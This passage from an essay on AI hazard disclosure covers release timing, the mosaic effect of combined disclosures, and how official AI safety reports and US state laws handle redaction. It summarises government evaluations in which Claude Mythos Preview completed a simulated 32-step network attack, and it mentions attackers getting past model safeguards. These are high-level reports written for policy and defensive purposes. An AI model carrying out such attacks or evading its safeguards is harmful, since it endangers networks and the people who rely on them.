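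The updated software still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. Waiting for a perfect fix might have meant never publishing, and the paper gave regulators a reason to ask DNA companies whether they had installed the update. The public version left out the most hazardous data, which a biosecurity organisation holds in several tiers, checking who is asking for it and why.

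Delay worked less well in 2013, when researchers withheld the sequence of a botulinum toxin. According to Lewis and colleagues, the journal agreed to the secrecy because nobody had developed an antitoxin. But the secrecy slowed work on an antitoxin, which would have removed the reason for withholding the sequence.

Tests published in 2016 contradicted the original claims. They showed that the toxin was a hybrid resembling two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, so the journal's reason had been wrong. The sequence could still have been dangerous, since a toxin can kill people who don't get treatment in time, but the results show that the journal should have arranged an independent test first. It could have asked for samples to go to another laboratory immediately and set a date to reconsider its decision when the results came back.

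### Setting the date

An author choosing a release date needs to compare how long a fix will take with how long other people will take to gain the same capability. Once attackers can find the method themselves, keeping it secret protects fewer people.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about four months. Suppose that on 1 March a company releases the first model that can unlock hire scooters without paying. On Epoch's estimate, open models will be able to do the same by about 1 July. The scooter firms need 12 weeks, until 24 May, to update every scooter. The company could plan to publish the method on 7 June, leaving two weeks for late repairs.

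If the update takes 26 weeks instead, it won't be ready until 30 August. For about two months, thieves will have a suitable model while the scooters remain unfixed. Publishing the method on 1 July would make this worse, because some thieves won't have thought of it. The company should withhold the method, but tell the scooter firms well before July how to limit the damage, for instance by locking the scooters away at night.

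The four months start when the first model gets the capability, not when someone notices it. If the company released the model on 1 March but discovered the problem on 1 May, it would have only two months left.

The average may also be wrong for scooters. Developers of open models may work hard on coding and neglect the skills this theft requires, or the reverse. Some may remove hazardous biology from their training data, which would make the lag longer for biological weapons. A thief could give an open model extra training for one task and catch up sooner. Thieves may not need an open model at all if they can get past the safeguards on the company's own. With a 12-week fix, the result depends heavily on which of these is true:

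| Lag for unlocking scooters | When thieves can do it | Compared with the fix on 24 May |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the safeguards fail | 1 March | 12 weeks too early |
| Two months | 1 May | 23 days too early |
| Four months | 1 July | 38 days to spare |
| Nine months | 1 December | About six months to spare |

The company would therefore do better to measure the lag than to assume it. It already has a test of whether a model can unlock scooters, so it can run that test on each strong open model when it comes out. If one of them nearly succeeds in April, the scooter firms need to hear about it that week.

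### When there is no fix to wait for

Some dangers, unlike a flaw in a bank's app, can't be fixed with a software update. No update will enable a grandfather to recognise a faked voice by ear, for example. Waiting to warn him only gives fraudsters more time, so the author should publish the advice immediately.

Whether to publish the method is a separate decision. Delaying its release helps only if something will make the method less harmful in the meantime, such as a new check at the bank or a better safeguard on the model. If the method will be just as harmful in two years, the author shouldn't promise to publish it then. The author should announce that the method is staying secret and set a date for reviewing that decision.

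Slow repairs are different because they eventually finish. Project Zero has rarely extended its deadline, but it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, very hard-to-fix flaws it found in computer chips.

### Delays that quietly become permanent

Repeated short extensions can keep something secret for years without anyone deciding that it should be. In June 2026, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten flaws whose details Anthropic still hadn't published after its 90-day deadline. Another 168 would reach the deadline within a month. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone could check his count against the ledger.

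In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported that Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were already overdue. With thousands of reports and few people to deal with them, an extension may well be the safest choice, but a company can keep granting extensions. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had missed its deadline. OpenAI's June 2025 policy on flaws the company finds in other people's software left the timing open-ended by default, so outsiders had no deadline to check.

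A good remedy is to make publication automatic. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will do this for flaws that outside researchers find in its products. Google will publish reports that arrive from 1 December 2026 and earn a reward of at least $10,000, but no sooner than 30 days after it fixes the flaw. The rule doesn't help if Google never fixes it.

Project Zero deals with that problem by listing overdue flaws separately. Such a list is most useful when it embarrasses its publisher, and five of the six flaws listed on 3 November were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. The oldest report was 231 days old.

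The company with the scooter problem could commit itself in a similar way:

> Our model can unlock some hire scooters without payment. The firms that run them are installing a fix. We will publish the method on 7 June. We may postpone this once, by up to 30 days, if many scooters still have no fix, and we will give the reason here. If we decide never to publish part of it, we will announce that on the same day.

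## Checking what separate disclosures reveal together

A company that releases details in stages, as in the scooter example, may publish a warning, a test score, a correction and a notice of delay about the same danger. Disclosures like these can be harmless separately but reveal something hazardous in combination, which is called the mosaic effect. Someone who judges each item correctly on its own can therefore still give away the method.

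### The mosaic argument in US courts

The name comes from American lawsuits over government secrets. In the 1970s, 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA) and others for intercepting their international messages without a warrant. They argued that the NSA could at least say whether it had intercepted each plaintiff's messages, since this would not reveal its methods.

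Robb (1978) called that argument "naive" in *Halkin v. Helms*, an appeals court opinion that went against the plaintiffs. A foreign government that had written to several plaintiffs could work out which circuits the NSA was monitoring by comparing those whose messages the agency had intercepted with those whose messages it had missed. Robb wrote that modern intelligence work was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair, and that courts should give the government's secrecy claims the "utmost deference".

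*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) applies the same idea to classifying documents. It allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the individual items don't, and if that connection itself meets the usual standards for classification.

Some specialists think it is a mistake to classify a collection of public items. Quist (1991), then a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that an adversary can collect the same items, so classifying the collection protects nothing and makes people take real secrets less seriously. He thought that when a compilation reveals a secret, someone has usually already made the mistake of releasing a key piece. Protecting a secret photograph that has been cut into a jigsaw means holding back enough pieces that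 the rest don't show the picture.

Quist did accept secrecy for a compilation when the compiler adds something, even if it is only the order of a list. In 1978 a court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its study titles, many of them unclassified, because the list was in date order and foreign analysts could have used it to see what worried the president and when. The court did not rule out a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order.

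Quist's advice to hold back a key piece suits AI companies better than the executive order's rule does, because companies can't take back what they have already published. But he was thinking of foreign governments, which have staff to collect scattered facts. An unskilled criminal might never collect them, so gathering public facts in one convenient place can still do harm.

### Sixty-four ways to cheat a till

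Suppose an AI company finds that its model can help people cheat a supermarket's self-service tills. It publishes a warning without the method. A thief who reads it can think of 64 methods that would fit. Over the next few months, four more details come out:

| Disclosure | What the thief learns | Methods that fit this clue alone | Methods that fit all the clues so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label in the model report, "weighing" | The trick involves the scales | 24 | 24 |
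| The name of a benchmark, "GreengrocerBench" | It involves fruit or vegetables | 24 | 9 |
| A sample question with the method blacked out | It takes two people | 21 | 3 |
| A correction to the list of affected tills | It only matters on tills with cameras | 21 | 1 |

The four disclosures together leave only one possible method, but someone who reviewed each separately would see that it left more than 20, and might approve all four.

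The last column assumes the clues are independent. For example, 24 out of 64 is three-eighths, so the benchmark's name leaves three-eighths of the 24 weighing methods, or nine. (The last two rows are rounded.) But the clues probably aren't independent, because fruit and vegetables are most of what these tills weigh. If all 24 weighing methods involve fruit or vegetables, the benchmark's name rules out none of them, and the four clues leave about three methods instead of one. If the second person's job is always to block the camera, the correction also adds nothing to the sample question, and about eight methods are left.

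Quist gives an extreme example of overlap, a list of 100 codes that each open the same computer system. Publishing the whole list does little more harm than publishing one code.

Clues can also reveal more together than independent clues would. Suppose the label had been "barcodes" instead of "weighing" and had still fitted 24 methods. Loose vegetables rarely have barcodes, so perhaps only two methods would fit both the label and the benchmark's name, but a reviewer who multiplied the fractions would have expected nine. Writing out the possible methods and crossing off those that don't fit is much safer.

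A disclosure can reveal too much even if it leaves several possible methods. A thief who tries one method each evening, in random order, will take about 32 evenings on average to find the right one among 64, but only four or five if there are eight.

It is hard to say exactly where the limit should be. Quist cites a puzzle about 500 missile silos, where the location of any one silo is unclassified but the full list is secret. Nobody had said whether a list of 23 or 498 silos was secret. A company can at least choose a limit before its first disclosure, such as 20 remaining methods, so that it isn't tempted to release one more detail each time.

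### Whether AI makes the pieces easier to assemble

Language models can read and compare many documents quickly, so they might make this kind of detective work much easier. Two results described earlier suggest this. AI agents identified people in interviews that Anthropic had released, and Claude Mythos Preview wrote working attacks from a software flaw's reference number and a pointer to its patch.

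Neither result shows whether a model can infer a withheld method from several safety disclosures, and no published study seems to test this. How much time or money such inference would save is therefore unknown.

Researchers could measure how much separate disclosures reveal together fairly safely by using software flaws whose details have since become public. They could give a model the original notice, the patch and any corrections, but not the final report, and record how often it identified the flaw and at what cost. They would need flaws too recent to be in the model's training data, and a group of people doing the same task for comparison.

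Until someone does this, companies should assume that attackers can assemble the pieces easily. A good starting point is Quist's rule for human readers, which is to assume that they are highly qualified in the subject and know everything already public about it.

### Reviewing a new disclosure

A company should check for the mosaic effect while writing a disclosure, when it can still change the text. The American Society of Access Professionals' *Exemption 1* (2023), a set of training slides on classified records, similarly describes classification by compilation as happening when an agency creates a document.

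The reviewer needs a record of everything already public about the danger, with dates and exact wording, including statements by partners, outside testers and officials. Ron Fouchier described his bird flu results at a conference before anyone tried to restrict them, and Senator Mark Warner repeated part of a private briefing on Mythos at a public hearing. In the till example, a supermarket manager might mention the benchmark's name in a talk.

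People can also collect the pieces by asking different sources. Quist describes a case where the US Army refused to give a reporter its ratings of 168 combat units, although each unit's rating seemed to be unclassified under the Army's own regulation. A lower court pointed out that 168 people could each have asked for one rating. An appeals court sided with the Army, but a company can't rely on a court to stop a journalist from asking each of its partners a different question. Partners need to know which details the company is holding back, or at least whom to ask before they answer.

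This record is itself a dangerous compilation, so the company should guard it as closely as the method.

The reviewer should then compare the new version of a document with all the old ones, because readers may have saved copies and any edit draws attention to the sentence that changed. The company could have corrected its list of tills more safely by telling the affected supermarkets privately and publishing only that it had done so.

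Redactions can also reveal what they hide. A black bar shows roughly how long the missing word is, and its position may narrow down the word much further. If an alphabetical list reads "cabbage, [redacted], cauliflower", the missing vegetable is probably a carrot. If a report has tests numbered 1 to 12 but no test 7, readers know that something is missing and roughly where it belongs. To avoid giving these clues, the company can replace every deletion with the same short marker, renumber the tests and shuffle the list. It may sometimes want to reveal the length of a missing passage, as in STREAM's sample question, but it should first check how many possible methods would fit that length.

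Finally, someone outside the project should try to work out the withheld point. The earlier test, in which one group of specialists sees the draft and another doesn't, also works here if both groups get the full public record. Each group should list every method they think possible, because a draft that cuts the list from 20 methods to two is a problem even if nobody picks the right one.

The people checking the draft should work at the company, on computers with no outside connection, and leave their notes there. They also need an AI model, since attackers will have one. It has to run on those same computers, because pasting the draft into a public chatbot would send it to another company.

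One correct guess may be luck. If five people each pick one of 64 methods at random, there is about an 8% chance that at least one will be right. Real people pick the most obvious methods first. This makes a lucky guess more likely, which is a good reason to have the second group.

All this could take several days, so it makes sense only for methods that could do serious harm. For the fake parking fines, one colleague spending an hour with the record and the draft would probably be enough.

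### An argument that can justify withholding anything

A company that takes the mosaic effect seriously may end up publishing very little. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, criticised the US government for this kind of overreach in a 2005 WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sum of Its Parts*. He thought the mosaic argument for secrecy had "a kind of limitless character", because almost any fact could become dangerous when combined with another. The argument is also nearly impossible to rebut, since the government only has to claim that an unknown adversary might use the information in an unknown way. Pozen worried that agencies would therefore use it when their other reasons for secrecy were weak.

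Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the public and the press. The government didn't show that any particular hearing was dangerous, and the court accepted the mosaic argument while saying it couldn't see the mosaic. Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case in which the argument had failed. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on how often the FBI used a type of search warrant that let it delay telling the target, and the court did its own analysis and ordered the statistics released. Pozen conceded that the government wins most national security cases anyway, so its record with mosaic arguments doesn't show that judges are especially gullible about them.

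Separate disclosures can reveal more together than they do individually. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls this uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument.

The public has had little chance to examine the government's evidence. *Operation Mosaic* (Gradecki, 2016), a request for FBI records, describes a test the bureau ran around 1980 on documents it had already released. The FBI concluded that someone could combine them to reveal protected information, such as an informant's identity. Gradecki wrote that the FBI had never published the results. When she asked for the records, the bureau replied that it had none. *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2019), a Department of Justice summary of a later lawsuit over records about the mosaic theory, reports that an appeals court found the FBI had not sufficiently explained its decisions.

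The best answer to Pozen is to make the claim specific enough to test. Anyone who wants to withhold an item because of the mosaic effect should have to name the inference, the other items it needs, and the harm that would follow. For the tills, a reviewer might write this internal note:

> The last line of the sample question shows that the trick takes two people, and our March report already shows that it involves the scales. Together, these facts cut the possible methods from 64 to eight, which a thief could try in just over a week. We should delete the last line and publish the rest of the question. We can also publish the benchmark's name, since it doesn't rule out any more methods.

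A colleague can check this by crossing out the items one at a time. If the thief could reach the same conclusion without the sample question, there is no reason to cut the question. Under this standard, the government would have had to explain what a suspect could learn from the FBI's statistics, and to give a separate reason for closing each deportation hearing.

Obama's order contains several safeguards that companies could copy. Officials must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. They can't classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. People with access to the information can challenge its classification without retribution and have an impartial official or panel review the challenge.

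The order also tells officials not to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to. That seems to conflict with Lewis and colleagues' advice to be cautious when a hazard is uncertain. A reasonable compromise is to publish if nobody can name an inference that the combined disclosures would allow, but to hold back if someone has named one and the doubt is about how many people could die as a result.

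This standard will sometimes fail, because an attacker may see a connection that every reviewer missed. For the most serious dangers, a company can leave a wider margin, for instance by stopping when 40 methods remain instead of 20. Outsiders also can't read the reviewer's notes, because the notes would give away the inference. An independent expert could read them and publish an opinion, and the company could publish how many items it has withheld because of such inferences. If it has withheld 60 details out of 70, people will be right to ask whether it is doing so to protect itself rather than the public.

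## Handling hazardous detail in official AI safety reports

Governments also leave hazardous detail out of what they publish about AI, and readers have just as much trouble working out why. Three official sources handle the problem differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises other people's research for governments around the world. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models itself and publishes short accounts of the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models but publishes longer accounts. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that anyone can download.

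| | International report | UK AISI on Mythos Preview and cyber trends | CAISI on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Misuse (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions, harm to jobs and human autonomy | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, hijacking of AI agents, weak safeguards against cyber and biological misuse |
| Numbers published | Other people's results, such as a model beating 94% of experts at fixing problems in virology | Success rates, steps completed, estimated human time, growth rates | Scores on nine benchmarks with margins of error, and how often models refused |
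| Left out | Classified data, and results that researchers withheld | The test tasks and the individual steps | Private test questions, and the number of biology questions |
| Omission stated? | Yes, but only in general terms | Partly: it describes its tests' limits | Partly: it labels some tests private |
| Omission explained? | Yes | No | No |

Bengio and colleagues write that researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons could accidentally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Many therefore test whether AI helps with a harmless substitute task, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the relevant data is often classified and that some test results are "withheld entirely due to sensitivity concerns", though their report doesn't estimate how many.

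The same report is less careful elsewhere. It names a freely available AI tool that it says was designed to create toxins. The tool was already public, so naming it is an attention hazard, and the report had figures that make the point without the name. In one study, 23% of the best biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A legislator needs to know only that about 14% of the best tools were in both groups.

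CAISI is more open about its cyber questions than its biology questions. It reports asking 30 cyber questions, all with a clearly malicious purpose, and lists their subjects, such as sabotage and getting past defences. It describes the biology test in two sentences, without giving the number of questions or explaining why it omitted the number. CAISI was probably being cautious, but the number of questions is one of the safest details to publish.

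The biology test also measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, but a model that gives long, wrong answers would do the same. CAISI doesn't report whether the answers would have helped anyone. A slide presentation by NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, lists tests of chemical and biological capabilities among CAISI's work. Readers can't tell whether CAISI ran such a test on GLM-5.2 and kept the result private, or never ran one.

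### The 32-step attack

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an attack of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. The model was the first to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

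Counting the steps a model completes gives an earlier warning than counting its successful attacks. The best model's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. Its three successes account for 96 of these, so its seven failures averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A legislator who had seen only the number of completed attacks would have thought this older model was harmless, although it was already getting halfway.

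The steps aren't equally hard or equally harmful. If the attacker can steal the data only at step 30, a model that always stops at step 22 does much less damage than its score suggests.

A policymaker can use the estimate of human time to judge how much skilled work the model can replace. A criminal gang probably doesn't need AI for a job that takes an expert five minutes, but 20 hours is half a working week, and many gangs don't have an expert to spare. The estimate doesn't show how long the model itself took, and the institute's post doesn't give that figure. A hospital whose security team takes four hours to respond to an alarm would want to know whether the model could finish sooner.

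A later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, double the earlier version's rate, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, a gap at least this big would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons even if the two versions were equally good. The later version's results on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement. It finished that simulation in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before.

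Both versions had the same public name, so someone quoting "three out of ten" could be describing a model that the developer had already improved. Official reports should give the date and version of each model tested.

Using the same simulation repeatedly also lets officials compare models without seeing the attack's steps. In July the British and American institutes ran it on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to let anyone download it. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the attack in one of ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5. These results show policymakers that a downloadable model could sometimes finish the attack less than four months after any model first did, which gives a rough idea of how long defenders have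 to prepare.

### What defenders still don't know

A hospital cannot tell from any of these results whether its own network would survive an attack. Nobody defended the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes had also deliberately built a route through the network, and the model started with access to it. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

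The information the hospital most needs is therefore missing because these tests didn't measure it. UK AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations. It should then publish which defences stopped the model, because a finding such as "A security team watching the network at night stopped nine attempts out of ten" would help a hospital decide what to pay for. It should not publish which steps the model failed, since an attacker could use that list to decide when to bring in a human.

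Until then, the institute recommends regular updates, strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logs, all of which a hospital can put in place without knowing any of the 32 steps.

News outlets drew very different conclusions from the post. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* treated it as a warning and used a word in the headline that isn't in the institute's post. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that the question was still open because the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The summary above Quinn's article went further, stating that the model "struggles more with complex, real‑world attack chains". The institute hadn't tested real-world attacks, so the summary seems to misreport a limit of the test as a limit of the model. Mythos Preview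 had done better on the simulated attack than any model before it.

The institute had tried to prevent a similar mistake about Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed, but the institute pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the result didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. This is a very good way to report a failure. It takes one sentence and gives attackers only a vague idea of where the model struggled, without identifying the step.

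UK AISI is similarly frank about trends. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models improved faster still. At the first rate, a one-hour task limit would grow to almost three hours in a year, and at the second, to almost six.

The institute also explains why these figures are uncertain, without showing any of the tasks. It had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. To compare models over time, it limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task, while the network simulations allowed up to 100 million, so the results understate what the newest models can do.

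### Why an international report can't use secrets

An international report can only include details that are safe to share with every participating government. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The countries included China, Ukraine, Israel and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States. These governments have no shared system of security clearances, and several would not trust each other with secrets. Both the drafts and the final text therefore have to leave out anything that Britain, for example, would withhold from China.

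The drafts also go to many people outside government. The report credits almost 50 companies and civil society organisations as reviewers, as well as individual experts. If a writer put a hazardous detail in a draft for the reviewers to assess, it could reach dozens of organisations before anyone removed it. So the writers have to decide what to leave out before they circulate a draft, and they can't ask most reviewers whether they left out too much.

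The International AI Safety Report relied on evidence published before December 2025, so readers can check most of it. But published evidence can be out of date or unrepresentative. UK AISI, which provides part of the report's secretariat, made an internal estimate of 4.7 months in the month the report came out. It published that estimate only later, so the report's readers couldn't have known about it.

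The report also described AI systems as unable to carry out cyberattacks on their own. In April, Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The writers could not have known about either, but an official who read the report in August might have thought the finding was still current. A short update would have helped more than extra detail in the original.

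Relying on published studies can also make a danger look smaller than it is. Suppose ten teams test whether a chatbot helps people poison a town's water. Six find that it doesn't and publish their results, while four find that it does and withhold theirs for fear of helping poisoners. A report based only on published work would then describe six studies, none of which found a danger. The bias can also run the other way, if companies publish frightening results to make their models sound powerful.

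The writers could reduce this problem by asking AI security institutes and companies how many relevant studies they have finished but not published. A reader who learns of four unpublished studies will at least know not to trust the six published ones completely. The count should include studies withheld for any reason, so that it doesn't reveal what they found.

Governments could also compare the public report with their own secret evidence. A government might announce, "Our cleared staff have seen nothing that contradicts the chapter on biological weapons." Such a statement would be useful if the government could be trusted, but a government that made one every year and then stopped would reveal that something had changed.

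### The US moves some testing behind closed doors

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

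The test tasks may contain working attacks, so there are good reasons to keep them secret. The reasons for hiding the threshold are weaker. Stating that a model is covered if it can finish a 20-hour attack at least half the time would tell attackers very little and would let outsiders see whether officials were applying the rule fairly. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework through which companies volunteer their models for review.

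At about the same time, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. If that was the reason, officials could have removed the hazardous parts of each report instead, as the US Government Accountability Office does. Senator Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

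CAISI was publishing again in July, but its assessments that month of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were both of Chinese models and included scores for American models only for comparison. This may reflect the centre's job, which includes comparing American models with foreign ones, and American companies may have given it access in confidence. But it also suits a government that wants businesses to buy American, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

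The two assessments also give different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI reported 21.4%, but the joint assessment later that month reported 24%. A different set-up might explain the gap, which doesn't change the conclusion that the American models did better. Still, a one-sentence explanation would have stopped readers from wondering whether either number was wrong.

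NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, gives its role as leading "unclassified evaluations". The public therefore gets one set of tests and intelligence officials get another, which makes it more important for each public report to mention whether a classified one exists.

### Redaction rules for developers

Developers' own reports are now subject to rules about redaction. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its equivalent, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

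| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removing text | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation owed to the public | The kind of information removed and the reason, as far as is safe | The same | None for individual removals |
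| Full text | The developer keeps what it removed for five years | The developer has to keep records | The EU's AI Office receives the full report |
| Who can see it | Nobody automatically | A new state office receives certain reports | The AI Office, except where national security law forbids it |

The American laws are better for the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York allows redactions only when necessary, and that the developer must describe their nature and justification where possible. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, adds that a developer can meet the reporting requirement by including the information in a model report, so the duty to explain redactions also applies to the documents that people read.

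"Redacted for public safety" is too vague to be much use. A developer could write this instead:

> We have left out how our testers got past a safeguard because we are still repairing it. The test results above include every successful attempt. We will decide by 1 September whether to publish the method.

The EU code is better for regulators, because they don't have to guess what was redacted. In California, a developer meets its duty by keeping the full text for five years, although the state's attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. The ideal rule would combine the two by giving the public an explanation and giving an official the full text to check it against.

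California does receive some information privately. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Martinez (2025) points out that the law lets developers redact only published documents, and she worries about their trade secrets and contracts with other companies. The limit makes sense for public safety because the state can't plan for a danger that a developer has redacted, but the office then has to protect what it receives.

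All these rules have a large gap, because they apply only to what a developer removes. A developer that writes a vague report from the start, such as "We tested the model for biological risks and were satisfied," has nothing to redact or explain. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by listing details that every report must include, such as the number of questions and the human score, and treating a missing item as a redaction.

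New York's definition of catastrophic risk creates another gap because it excludes information from a model if people can get it in substantially similar form from a public source other than an AI model. A model that finds a dangerous passage in an obscure thesis might therefore fall outside the definition, although that model would count under Lewis and colleagues' test of what is widely available.

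### Telling caution from lack of evidence

Readers of official reports often can't tell whether information is missing because it is dangerous or because nobody knows it. Sometimes both reasons apply. If the law stops researchers from testing whether AI helps people make a real weapon, the evidence is missing because of that precaution, and there is no secret result to release.

Official authors could remove most of the confusion with a few standard phrases:

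| What happened | What the report could state |
|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | "We have not tested this against a defended network." |
| The test couldn't answer the question | "The model got stuck before it reached the industrial equipment, so we can't judge that skill." |
| The law prevented a direct test | "We tested a harmless substitute. We don't know how well the result applies to a weapon." |
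| The results are not ready | "A trial is under way and has not reported." |
| The authors are withholding a result | "We tested this. We never publish results of this kind, whatever they show." |

The first two are close to what UK AISI already writes. Bengio and colleagues do something similar for the third and fourth.

"Withheld" is the hardest term to use honestly in these reports, because an institute has to withhold its reassuring results too, or readers will take the word to mean "dangerous". The public then misses good news, and developers lose credit for safe models. To limit these losses, an institute could withhold all results on a narrow subject, such as how well a model helps with one stage of making a biological weapon, and publish everything else.

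In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI could have stated how many biology questions it asked, explained that it was keeping their subjects private to avoid pointing people to them, and said that it had not checked whether the answers were correct. If it had checked, it could have used the last phrase in the table instead. Either version would have been no longer than the two sentences it published.
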